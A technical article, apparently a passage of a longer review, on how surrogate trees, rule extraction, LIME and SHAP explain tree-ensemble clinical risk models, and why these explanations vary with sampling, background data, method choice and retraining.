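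*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* (Santana, Katayama and colleagues, 2026) reports surrogate trees for four trials of heart failure drugs, with R² values of 0.54, 0.59, 0.64 and 0.67. The trees imitate a linear model of how much each patient benefits from the drug, so these figures are not evidence about tree ensembles. They do show that a small tree can lose a third or more of the variation even when the original model only adds up terms, because the tree must replace dozens of small contributions with at most eight leaves. In each trial, the tree and the model also classified roughly one patient in five differently as having high or low predicted benefit.

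Wongvibulsin and colleagues suggest that a surrogate tree with a high R² could replace the ensemble for future predictions. The patient's path through the tree would then be the actual reason for the prediction. The hospital would first have to test the tree against real outcomes, as it would any other model.

### Trees and rules taken from the forest

An ordinary surrogate only sees the forest's predictions. Other methods use the forest's own trees. The most representative tree is the existing tree with the smallest average distance to all the others. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, use a distance that depends on which inputs the trees split on and how near the top. Each split on an input v counts 1 at the top of the tree, 1/2 one level down, 1/4 on the next level and so on. Adding these up and dividing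 by the number of levels gives a usage score U(v), and the distance between two trees is

d = Σ [ U₁(v) − U₂(v) ]²,

where the sum runs over all inputs.

In the invented forest, Tree 1 scores 0.50 for age and 0.25 for creatinine, while Tree 2 scores 0 for age and 1 for creatinine. With only two trees, the average distances are tied, so neither can be picked as the representative. Suppose the forest had a third tree that splits on creatinine first and then on age, scoring 0.25 for age and 0.50 for creatinine. Its average distance to the other trees is 0.22, against 0.47 for Tree 1 and 0.56 for Tree 2, so it becomes the representative.

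The chosen tree is a real part of the model, but trees in a forest are often large and somewhat arbitrary. Each split considers only a random selection of inputs, so even the top split may use an irrelevant one. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 8 relevant and 92 irrelevant inputs. The most representative tree typically had 671 splits and used all 92 irrelevant inputs.

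An artificial representative tree avoids some of this. The algorithm builds a new tree from splits that occur in the forest, each time adding the split that brings the new tree closest to the forest. Analysts often restrict the algorithm to inputs that pass an importance test. The resulting tree is small, but the algorithm is designed to match the forest's choice of inputs rather than its predictions. Each leaf gives the average actual outcome of the training patients in it, which can differ from what the forest predicts for them.

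A single tree can also miss patterns that only some of the forest's trees contain. Kronziel and colleagues therefore sorted the trees into up to ten clusters and took one representative from each. In simulations and on 19 real datasets, larger sets of representatives generally matched the forest better. But a doctor would then have to read and average up to ten paths, which brings back part of the original problem.

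Rule extraction breaks the forest into rules, one for each path from the top of a tree to a leaf, such as "if the patient is 75 or over and creatinine is raised, predict 0.70". The inTrees method collects these rules, drops redundant conditions and builds an ordered list, preferring rules with few errors, then those that cover many patients, then short ones. A patient's prediction comes from the first rule on the list that fits. That rule is a short explanation, but the reader also needs to know that no earlier rule applied. Like an artificial representative tree, inTrees takes its predictions from real outcomes, so the list may not reproduce the forest's predictions.

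SIRUS, short for "stable and interpretable rule set", keeps the rules that occur most often across a forest's trees. It allows only a few cut-offs for each input, so that different trees produce identical rules. Mairhöfer and colleagues used it as a surrogate by growing a second forest on the first forest's predictions. Each rule gives one number to patients who meet its conditions and another to those who don't, for example 0.45 with raised creatinine and 0.15 without. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, so every rule contributes to every patient's prediction. With the default of ten rules, the explanation looks more like a list of attributions than a path. A rule that matters only for a rare kind of patient may not occur often enough to be kept.

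### One tree that matches the ensemble exactly

A born-again tree is a single tree that makes the same prediction as the ensemble for every possible combination of inputs, so its fidelity is perfect for each patient as well as on average. For the invented model, this tree needs only four leaves, one for each combination of age and creatinine, and our patient's path leads to a prediction of 0.60.

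A single tree that reproduces a forest exactly may be too large to read. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that the smallest possible depth of such a tree is never more than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, and that for some forests it equals that sum. For Lundberg and colleagues' kidney disease model, with 2,300 trees of depth up to 5, this limit is 11,500 levels. The real minimum could be far lower, but the limit is too high to guarantee a readable tree.

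Finding the smallest exact tree is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case without the time growing explosively. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution that modern solvers can still handle many large cases of NP-hard problems. But a fast solver wouldn't help if the smallest exact tree were too large to read.

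Another drawback of exactness is that a born-again tree must match the ensemble even for patients who can't exist. Suppose again that Tree 2 splits on urea, which always matches creatinine in the invented hospital. The smallest exact tree then has six leaves and three levels instead of four and two. The two extra leaves are for older patients with only one of the two measurements raised, so no real patient will reach them. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* notes that born-again trees contain many regions like these, which don't help classify real cases.

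### Fitting a simple model around one patient

A local surrogate imitates the ensemble only near one patient, where a simple model has a better chance of being accurate. LIME, whose full name is "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", usually fits a linear model. It creates artificial patients by varying the patient's values, runs the ensemble on them and gives each one a weight that falls with its distance from the patient. It then finds the coefficients b that minimize

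Σ wₖ × [ f(zₖ) − b₀ − Σ bⱼ zₖⱼ ]²,

where f is the ensemble, zₖ is an artificial patient, wₖ is its weight and zₖⱼ is its value for input j. The outer sum runs over the artificial patients and the inner one over the inputs.

The explanation depends on the weights, which define the neighbourhood. For the invented patient, we can create equal numbers of samples for all four combinations of age and creatinine, and reduce a sample's weight by the same factor for each input that differs from the patient's.

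| Factor for each changed input | Coefficient for age | Coefficient for creatinine | Linear model's prediction for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone counts equally) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1/4 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Close to 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The top row matches the average effects over the whole population. The bottom row matches what happens when we change this patient's inputs one at a time. The analyst can get any answer between these two by choosing a different factor. None of the rows matches the SHAP values of 0.125 and 0.175, because a LIME coefficient measures how the prediction responds to an input, whereas SHAP divides the prediction's difference from the baseline among the inputs.

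A narrow neighbourhood can fail with continuous measurements, even though it looks best in this table, because a tree ensemble's predictions change in steps. Suppose the model's highest cut-off for creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL and the patient's level is 2.8. If all the artificial patients have levels between 2.3 and 3.3, the differences in creatinine between them don't affect the ensemble's predictions, and the coefficient for creatinine is zero. A wider neighbourhood would cross the cut-off and give a positive coefficient. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, describe the choice of neighbourhood as an unsolved difficulty and the resulting instability as a major drawback of LIME.

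Elshawi and colleagues applied LIME and Shapley values to their hypertension model. For one 64-year-old patient, the model predicted a 0.98 probability of high risk. Age, race and low exercise capacity raised the risk in the LIME explanation, whereas age, race and three other inputs lowered it in the Shapley explanation.

The difference in what the two methods measure is unlikely to explain this conflict by itself. Shapley values must add up to the gap between 0.98 and the average prediction, which is probably large and positive because only about 35% of the patients developed hypertension. The eight inputs not shown would therefore have to outweigh all five in the plot. A simpler possibility is that the plot shows contributions to the "low risk" class, which would reverse every sign.

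AraucanaXAI fits a small tree around the patient instead of a linear model. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, explain that it forms a set of neighbours by adding artificial patients to the training data through oversampling. It then grows a tree on this set and turns the patient's path into an if-then rule. Because a tree can represent interactions, the rule can combine features such as age and creatinine. Parimbelli, Buonocore and Nicora, in *Why did AI get this one wrong?*, list higher fidelity and the ability to handle non-linear boundaries among its advantages.

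A local tree's rule also depends on which neighbours are used to fit it. If they include patients of all ages, the tree for the invented patient can predict 0.60 for patients who are 75 or over with raised creatinine. If all the neighbours are 75 or over, the tree can't split on age, and the rule becomes 0.60 for patients with raised creatinine. Its prediction is exactly right, but age has disappeared from the explanation, as it did when SHAP compared the patient only with older patients.

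Bergomi and colleagues tested AraucanaXAI on a gradient-boosted model that predicts whether people with COVID-19 need to be admitted to hospital. In 48 of 50 cases, the local tree reached the same decision as the model. In the other two, a doctor would have read reasons for the opposite decision, but software could easily detect and flag such mismatches. SHAP agreed with the model in all 50 cases because its values add up to the model's prediction by design. Clinicians in the study preferred SHAP, mainly for its simplicity.

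### Which method did best in the 2026 comparison?

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 surrogate and rule extraction methods for random forests, using 11 simulation settings and 67 real datasets, 28 with a numeric outcome and 39 with a class outcome. In most surrogate trees, they required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which limited the trees to about ten leaves.

Two other kinds of tree, SLIM and CTree, also did well. SLIM fits a separate linear model in each leaf instead of a constant. For the invented model, it reaches an R² of 1 with one split on age, while an ordinary tree needs three splits. After that split, the prediction for younger patients is 0.10, plus 0.20 if creatinine is raised, and for older patients it is 0.20, plus 0.40 if creatinine is raised. CTree keeps constant leaves but uses statistical tests to choose which input to split on, which reduces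 ordinary trees' tendency to favour inputs with many possible cut-offs.

The table shows the leading methods on the real datasets.

| Goal | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and an ordinary surrogate tree |
| Use the same inputs as the forest | Most representative tree, then SIRUS | Most representative tree, then inTrees |
| Keep the explanation small | Artificial representative tree | Artificial representative tree, with CTree close |
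| Predict the real outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. The most representative tree matched the forest's inputs best but matched its predictions rather poorly on those datasets. No method was best for every goal, and Mairhöfer and colleagues advise choosing a method to suit the purpose.

The comparison is the broadest so far, but it has several limitations for hospital use. The half on class outcomes leaves out SLIM and SIRUS because their software could not handle most of those outcomes. Risk models fall between the two halves, since they predict a number for a yes-or-no outcome. The size measure counts SLIM's splits but not the coefficients in its leaves, which makes SLIM look simpler than it is. The table ranks methods by average performance, so the best method for a dataset may still imitate the forest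 badly, and a good average may hide large errors for individual patients.

### Similar predictions from different variables

A surrogate can match a forest's predictions without using the same inputs. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was present. RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms, matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different inputs. When the real effects were linear, a linear surrogate also matched the predictions well, but the inputs it used had low similarity to the forest's. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that close predictions alone don't justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's.

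This can happen because related inputs carry much of the same information. In the invented hospital, a surrogate tree gains exactly as much from splitting on urea as on creatinine, so the software may pick either. The explanation for our patient could then be "urea is raised, so the risk is 0.45", although neither tree in the forest uses urea. Both surrogates have 64% fidelity, and nobody could distinguish them by testing them on real patients.

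More than one surrogate may have perfect fidelity. SLIM can split the invented patients on creatinine first and fit a linear effect of age in each group. For patients with raised creatinine, the prediction is then 0.30, plus another 0.30 if the patient is 75 or over. This is as exact as splitting on age first. But a doctor would read our patient's 0.60 as a base risk of 0.30 plus 0.30 for age if the surrogate splits on creatinine first, and as 0.20 plus 0.40 for creatinine if it splits on age first.

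Limiting the surrogate's size also affects which inputs appear in it. A tree with ten leaves can split on at most nine inputs, so it must leave out most inputs of a forest that adds up many small effects. An input missing from the surrogate may still affect the ensemble's prediction.

### Why surrogate trees are unstable

Tree-growing algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best split at each point and never reconsider it. If two splits score almost the same, a small change in the data can change which one is chosen, and every split below it may then change too. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that this makes a surrogate an unreliable explanation even when the ensemble stays the same.

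The sildenafil trial in Santana and colleagues' paper may be an example. In the text, the surrogate tree splits first on edema (swelling from excess fluid), but in the figure caption it splits first on diabetes. Both give an R² of 0.540. This could be a slip, or the text and caption could describe two versions of the tree. Either way, readers can't use the R² to tell which tree is right.

A surrogate has one advantage over a tree trained on real outcomes. Patients with known outcomes are scarce, but the ensemble can label as many artificial patients as we like. Zhou and colleagues use this to settle each split before moving on to the next:

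1. Take the training patients who reach this point in the tree and create artificial patients by adding random noise to their values. For a category, switch to a neighbouring one with a small probability.
2. Run the ensemble on the artificial patients.
3. Score the candidate splits and estimate, for each rival, the probability that a fresh batch of artificial patients would favour it over the current best.
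4. Add up these probabilities. If the total is above a chosen limit, create more artificial patients and repeat. Otherwise, make the split.

The number of artificial patients needed is roughly

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²,

where n is the current number, p is the current total probability, α is the limit, and z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For example, if 1,000 artificial patients leave a total of 0.30 and the limit is 0.10, the split needs about 6,000. Halving the difference in score between two splits quadruples the number required. If two splits tie exactly, no number is enough, so the software stops at a maximum and takes the current best.

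To test the method, Zhou and colleagues built 100 trees from the same simulated forest. With a maximum of one million artificial patients per split, all 100 trees had the same structure, while lower limits produced several different structures. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time, and raising the limit barely changed this figure. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity even when its structure is partly due to chance.

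They also applied the method to a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 respondents. The resulting tree uses at most five questions per person and matches the full forest's prediction in 90% of cases. With up to 500,000 artificial respondents per split, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. Many splits used all 500,000, probably because many of the 88 questions were nearly interchangeable. Surrogates grown from a few hundred or a few thousand patients, as in most medical studies, are likely to be less stable.

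A second test helps decide when to stop splitting by checking whether the forest's predictions within a leaf vary more than they would from the chance selection of training patients alone. In 500 simulated datasets where one split was enough, the test allowed that split in all but three and never allowed a second. In the depression data and in a dataset on reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth while the test still found real differences within the leaves, so the five-question tree is stable but doesn't capture all the differences in the forest's predictions.

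Artificial patients can also show whether the forest uses creatinine or urea. Random noise will occasionally produce a patient with raised creatinine and normal urea. The forest's prediction for that patient depends on creatinine, so with enough such patients the surrogate will reliably split on creatinine rather than urea. Like interventional SHAP, this method identifies the right input by running the model on patients who could not exist.

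The method holds the ensemble fixed, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a forest trained on different patients would lead to a different tree. They also distinguish two uses of a surrogate. If the small tree makes the predictions itself, its path is a fair explanation even if chance helped shape it, but if the tree only explains the ensemble's predictions, the explanation should be reproducible. A team can check this by rebuilding the surrogate 100 times and reporting how often the patient's rule stays the same.

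## Why explanations of the same prediction differ when the model is fixed

Rebuilding a surrogate tree can change a patient's rule even though the ensemble and its prediction stay the same. SHAP and LIME explanations can also change when recomputed. On Monday, a doctor may see raised creatinine as the main reason for a patient's predicted risk of 0.60, and on Tuesday may see age as the main reason for the same 0.60.

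An explanation of the same prediction can change for three reasons even if nobody has retrained the model or changed the patient's data. The software may have drawn new random samples while computing the explanation, the background data may be different, or someone may have switched to another method. The first two affect only some algorithms.

| Algorithm | Varies with random sampling inside the explainer | Varies with the background data |
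|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | No | No, it uses patient counts stored in the trees |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | No | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP | Yes, unless they cover every subset or order | Yes |
| LIME | Yes | Yes, through the data used to generate artificial patients |
| ICE curve | No | No |

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that LIME's artificial patients make its explanations unstable for patients who have few similar people in the data or who lie near a decision boundary. Those are often the patients whose predictions a doctor most wants explained.

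### How a sample of background patients can change the order

Suppose the hospital explains the invented patient's prediction using interventional TreeSHAP with 100 randomly chosen background patients. With the whole population as the background, creatinine receives 0.175 and age 0.125, a gap of 0.05. With a single background patient, creatinine can be ahead by as much as 0.40 or behind by as much as 0.30, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging over 100 patients reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 / √100 = 0.025.

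The average gap therefore falls below zero in about 2% of samples, which puts age first. With 25 background patients, this happens in about 15% of samples. If the true gap were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the order would be wrong about a third of the time even with 100 patients. The attributions typically move by less than 0.02, but when the order changes, a doctor who reads only the top line sees a different leading risk factor.

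*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found a similar pattern in a deep learning model. The study drew 100 backgrounds of 100 records each and 100 backgrounds of 1,000 records each. Explanations varied less with the larger backgrounds, both for single patients and for the model as a whole. In the whole-model rankings, the most and least important inputs kept their places better than those in the middle, probably because the middle inputs were nearly tied in importance. Such near-ties also occur in tree ensembles.

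### Repeating the explanation five times

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how often explanations of a fixed model change. They trained a single decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer (a more elaborate neural network for tabular data). They explained each test record five times, using a new sample of 100 background records each time, and compared all ten pairs of explanations.

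One of the four main datasets is medical. It covers 392 women of Pima heritage and has eight inputs, such as glucose and body mass index, for predicting diabetes. The other three concern credit and income. Hwang and colleagues used three measures of disagreement:

- Euclidean distance is the square root of Σ (φᵢ − φ′ᵢ)², where φᵢ and φ′ᵢ are input i's attributions in the two runs. It measures how far the numbers moved.
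- Top-3 Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of inputs in both top threes divided by the number in either. Replacing one of the three gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and replacing all three gives 1.
- Rank-biased overlap compares the two full rankings from the top down and gives early positions more weight.

A difference counted as large if it exceeded a threshold based on partly random explanations. The thresholds are not equally strict. For the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125, while the sizes of the attributions for one prediction in the study typically added up to about 0.40. The Jaccard threshold is so low that any change in which three features rank highest exceeds it.

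It is therefore not very reassuring that the share of pairs above the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0% for every model and dataset. The top three features changed much more often. The table gives the highest share for any of the five models, using Kernel SHAP and random backgrounds.

| Dataset | Records | Inputs | Highest share of pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
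| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

All four maximums come from FT-Transformer, so the rates for the random forest and XGBoost are no higher than these. On Give Me Some Credit, every model's rate was at least 10%, so both tree ensembles fall between 10% and 49%. Even at 10%, one pair of runs in ten differed on which three inputs mattered most.

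The study's most striking figures come from neural networks and should not be applied to tree ensembles. For FT-Transformer, the leading input differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit but in only 5.9% on the diabetes data. In an additional test on 420 heart rhythm records with 278 inputs, the leading input differed in 34% to 38% of pairs, again only for neural networks.

On three of the four datasets, Hwang and colleagues had ten inputs or fewer and used enough samples for Kernel SHAP to evaluate every subset of inputs, so the differences between runs came from the choice of the 100 background records. Interventional TreeSHAP would give the same values for the random forest if it used the same records, so an exact algorithm would not have prevented most of this variation.

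### Repeatable answers from clustered backgrounds

Using cluster averages of the training data as the background makes explanations much more repeatable. In the same study, K-Means clustering gave nearly the same explanation in every run. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 78% to 90% of these explanations, depending on the model, had different top three features from the explanation computed with all 36,000 training records. For the single decision tree, the figure was 89% with clustering and 6% with 100 randomly chosen records.

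Averages make poor background patients partly because a tree's predictions change in steps. In the version of the invented model with cut-offs at 1.3 and 1.5 mg/dL, an older patient with a creatinine of 0.9 has a predicted risk of 0.20 and one with 2.3 has a risk of 0.60, an average of 0.40. If we merge them into one patient with their average creatinine of 1.6, the prediction is 0.60. Clustering would give the same 0.60 every time, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the problem.

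### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions (between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the rankings for confident predictions were less stable for several types of model.

Confident predictions may have small attributions that are close together. In a dataset where only 6.7% of people had serious payment problems, a confident prediction of 0.03 is only about 0.04 below the average, which leaves very little to divide among ten inputs. The same would apply to a rare complication, where most patients have a confidently low predicted risk.

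The explanation of a high predicted risk can also be unstable. FT-Transformer gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk, but no input ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. This applicant's explanation was unusually unstable, as the median applicant had three inputs that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

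### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and the direction of each input's effect.

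The team defined six measures based on these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share. Rank agreement also requires the shared inputs to be in the same positions, and sign agreement requires them to push the prediction in the same direction. Signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of inputs chosen by the user.

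Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed across model types. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. The results don't apply directly to a hospital's random forest, because the people interviewed worked in technology and finance and some of the methods need gradients, which tree ensembles lack.

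Later medical studies differ widely in how much agreement they report between explanation methods. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME ranked the same three predictors highest: diabetes, age and the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when an input's values are shuffled across the whole test set, so it can't explain a single patient's prediction.

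*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared the five inputs that SHAP and LIME each ranked most important. On average, the two lists shared 4.0 inputs for a random forest, 3.5 for XGBoost and 2.5 for logistic regression. The data had only 12 inputs, so two random lists of five would share about 2.1. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which concerns eye movements rather than patient risk, also found good agreement for ensembles. Rank correlations were 0.83 for a random forest and 0.72 for XGBoost, but only 0.24 for a single tree.

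There is little direct evidence on how often SHAP and LIME disagree about the same patient's prediction from a tree ensemble. Two studies compared a global SHAP ranking with LIME explanations of selected cases, so even perfect methods could have disagreed. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues' *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* found poor to moderate agreement for hospital readmission and patient deterioration, but each method explained a different model. Elshawi and colleagues compared explanations of one prediction, but a reversed class label could explain why LIME and the Shapley values conflicted.

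### Is disagreement an error?

Two correct calculations can rank the inputs differently. One example is the patient with both risk factors in the invented hospital where 90% of patients have raised creatinine. SHAP ranks age first (0.145, against 0.035 for creatinine), while LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood ranks creatinine first (0.40, against 0.30 for age). The feature agreement for the top input is 0, although neither result contains random error.

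According to the diabetes study, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance measure different things, and no theory implies they should converge. This is right, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. An analyst can first rerun each method several times to see whether random variation is large enough to explain the difference. If it isn't, the analyst can check that both methods explain the same class, on the same output scale and with suitable background data. Any remaining difference probably arises because the methods measure different things. The analyst should then choose the method that measures what the doctor wants to know, rather than average the two rankings, because the average would measure neither thing.

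Agreement between SHAP and LIME also proves less than some studies claim, because both methods explain the same model. If the model in the heart failure study learned a spurious pattern from the hospital's records, the two explanations could match perfectly and both reflect that pattern. The study goes too far in treating the matching top three features as strong evidence that these are the core predictors whatever the method.

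### Small changes in the patient's own data

An explanation may also change because the patient's recorded values change. A slightly different creatinine reading can make both the prediction and the TreeSHAP values jump if it crosses one of the ensemble's cut-offs. Changes in two readings can also offset each other, leaving the prediction the same but changing the explanation.

Suppose Tree 2 splits on urea, and the older patient's creatinine and urea are both close to their cut-offs. Two blood samples taken an hour apart could give the following interventional SHAP values.

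| Blood sample | Age | Creatinine | Urea | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine just above its cut-off, urea just below | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Creatinine just below its cut-off, urea just above | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The predicted risk is 0.40 both times, but the contributions of creatinine and urea have swapped signs. A doctor would see two conflicting explanations of the same clinical state.

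*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested a cruder change, grouping numerical inputs into a few bins. In one test with three bins, the median change in the SHAP values was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially even though the prediction hardly did. The top of the ranking never changed, which is somewhat reassuring for someone who reads only the first three inputs. With five or more bins, the effect on LIME was no larger than the difference between two LIME runs on identical data.

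Missing values can cause larger errors. If the invented patient's creatinine test is missing and the hospital's software fills in a normal result, the predicted risk is 0.20 and creatinine's SHAP value is −0.175. Normal creatinine then appears as a reason for the low risk, although nobody measured it. Rerunning SHAP would give the same values, so the display needs to mark which results the software filled in.

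### Remedies and their limits

A larger background reduces sampling error. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of explanation pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, the disagreement rate rounded to zero when all 313 training patients were used. On German Credit, explanations of neural networks still disagreed in about 9% to 13% of pairs with the full background, because Kernel SHAP had to sample from the 65,536 subsets of 16 inputs.

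Tree ensembles avoid that last problem because interventional TreeSHAP doesn't sample subsets. It is also usually fast enough to use the full background dataset for one patient.

However, a larger sample doesn't determine who should be in the background. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compared a clinical background in which the rarer outcome made up 8.8% of cases with one in which it made up half. With the balanced background, the ranking of inputs changed somewhat, and most of the 14 SHAP values that had looked out of line with the general pattern no longer did. The paper presents this as an improvement. But the balanced group is much sicker or healthier than the hospital's actual population, so the SHAP values no longer explain how a patient's prediction differs from the average for that population.

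Exact algorithms remove sampling noise inside the explainer, though path-dependent values can still depend on the order of the trees' splits. For models without an exact algorithm, *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) makes Kernel SHAP more stable by choosing subsets of inputs less randomly, layer by layer according to their size. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva point out in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that for some models even exact SHAP values are misleading about which inputs have more influence on a prediction.

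The usual remedy for random variation in LIME's explanations is to run it repeatedly. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes running it 20 times for each case. Averaging 20 independent runs would reduce the random error to less than a quarter of that in a single run, but the result would still depend on the width of the neighbourhood, which is the same in every run. Fixing the random seed makes a single run repeatable but only hides the variation.

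Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the variation, including each input's median attribution, its range, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it reached the top three. This takes little computing time for one patient. Their slowest reported example took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or under ten seconds per person for each run. With 100 random background patients, the invented patient's report could give attribution ranges of 0.14 to 0.21 for creatinine and 0.10 to 0.15 for age, each of which would cover about 95% of samples.

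A doctor could see from these ranges that both inputs raise the predicted risk and that creatinine probably contributes more. Hwang and colleagues do not settle how best to communicate such ranges to non-experts. They call an input stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs, but they offer this rule only as an illustration. The ranges also do not account for retraining the model. On the two smaller datasets in their study, retraining generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explainer did.

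## Why explanations change when the model is trained again

Hospitals retrain risk models as new data arrive, and the new model can give a patient the same risk for a different reason. Suppose the invented hospital retrains its two trees, and both now split on urea instead of creatinine. The two measurements always match in this hospital, so the new ensemble predicts the same risk as the old one for every real patient. But the interventional SHAP values change for the patient with a risk of 0.60.

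| | Age | Creatinine | Urea | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Second ensemble | 0.125 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.125 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 0.60 |

A doctor would see creatinine as the main reason before retraining and urea afterwards. Both explanations are correct for their own model, and patients' outcomes can't show which model is better because the two agree on every real patient. Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same event. (Conditional SHAP would explain both ensembles in the same way.)

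Chance often decides which model a hospital ends up with. When two splits score almost the same, a handful of patients can determine which one the algorithm chooses, as with surrogate trees. The order of the columns or a random draw of inputs can also determine the choice.

### How boosting can favour one of two related inputs

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that boosting magnifies such accidents. Suppose the first tree happens to split on creatinine. The split removes some of the error that either measurement could have explained, so both become less useful to the next tree. The paper proposes that creatinine still keeps a slight advantage, because its split shaped the remaining errors. Over hundreds of trees, this advantage builds up until creatinine has most of the credit.

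A split on creatinine removes more of creatinine's signal than of urea's. In simple cases, this would make urea the better choice for the next tree, so it isn't obvious that creatinine should keep an advantage. Caraker and colleagues present the lasting advantage as a hypothesis, so the experiments matter more than the verbal argument.

They simulated 5,000 cases with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. The outcome depended on the average of each group, so the five inputs in a group deserved equal credit. They then measured how much of a group's total importance went to its top input when the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Equal credit would give the top input 20%. In a single boosted model, its share rose steadily as they added trees. When they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat.

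They also measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repeated runs. Two of the approaches they compared take the average of SHAP values over several models. One retrains the model with different random seeds. The other, DASH, trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, and selects up to 30 that use the inputs differently from one another.

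| Approach | Stability with unrelated inputs | Stability at correlation 0.9 | Prediction error at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average over different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

The very large model had roughly as many trees as DASH but was the least stable, which Caraker and colleagues take as strong evidence for their mechanism. However, the large model was also the least stable when the inputs were unrelated, and its gap to DASH was already nearly half as large as at correlation 0.9. It also predicted worst, so some of its instability may come from overfitting. The test of tree count is better evidence because it measures how credit is divided within a group of related inputs.

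The differences in the simulation are small, but they were much larger on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Several of these, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure nearly the same thing, and 21 pairs have absolute correlations above 0.9. Stability was 0.376 for the best of 30 models, but rose to 0.862 with averaging over seeds and to 0.925 with DASH. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 didn't help (0.339). Every run used the same training data, so all of this instability came from the random seeds and the choice of model.

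On a California housing dataset whose eight inputs are less closely related, DASH raised stability only from 0.969 to 0.978, a difference that was not statistically significant. A hospital therefore can't assume that its rankings are as unstable as those in the breast cancer data. All these figures describe rankings over a cohort, not the chance that one patient's explanation will change.

### Why a forest's trees behave differently

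A random forest grows its trees independently, so the use of creatinine in one tree can't influence the next. Suppose a forest has 500 trees, and each makes the invented model's predictions using either creatinine or urea, with equal probability. Creatinine's SHAP value is then 0.175 times the share of trees that use it. In about 95% of retrained forests, that value is between 0.080 and 0.095. If a boosted model nearly always keeps using whichever variable it used first, creatinine's value could instead be close to 0.175 after one training run and close to 0 after the next.

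The forest's values are stable, but the order of creatinine and urea is still random, because whichever appears in slightly more trees ranks higher. Age, at 0.125, now ranks above both.

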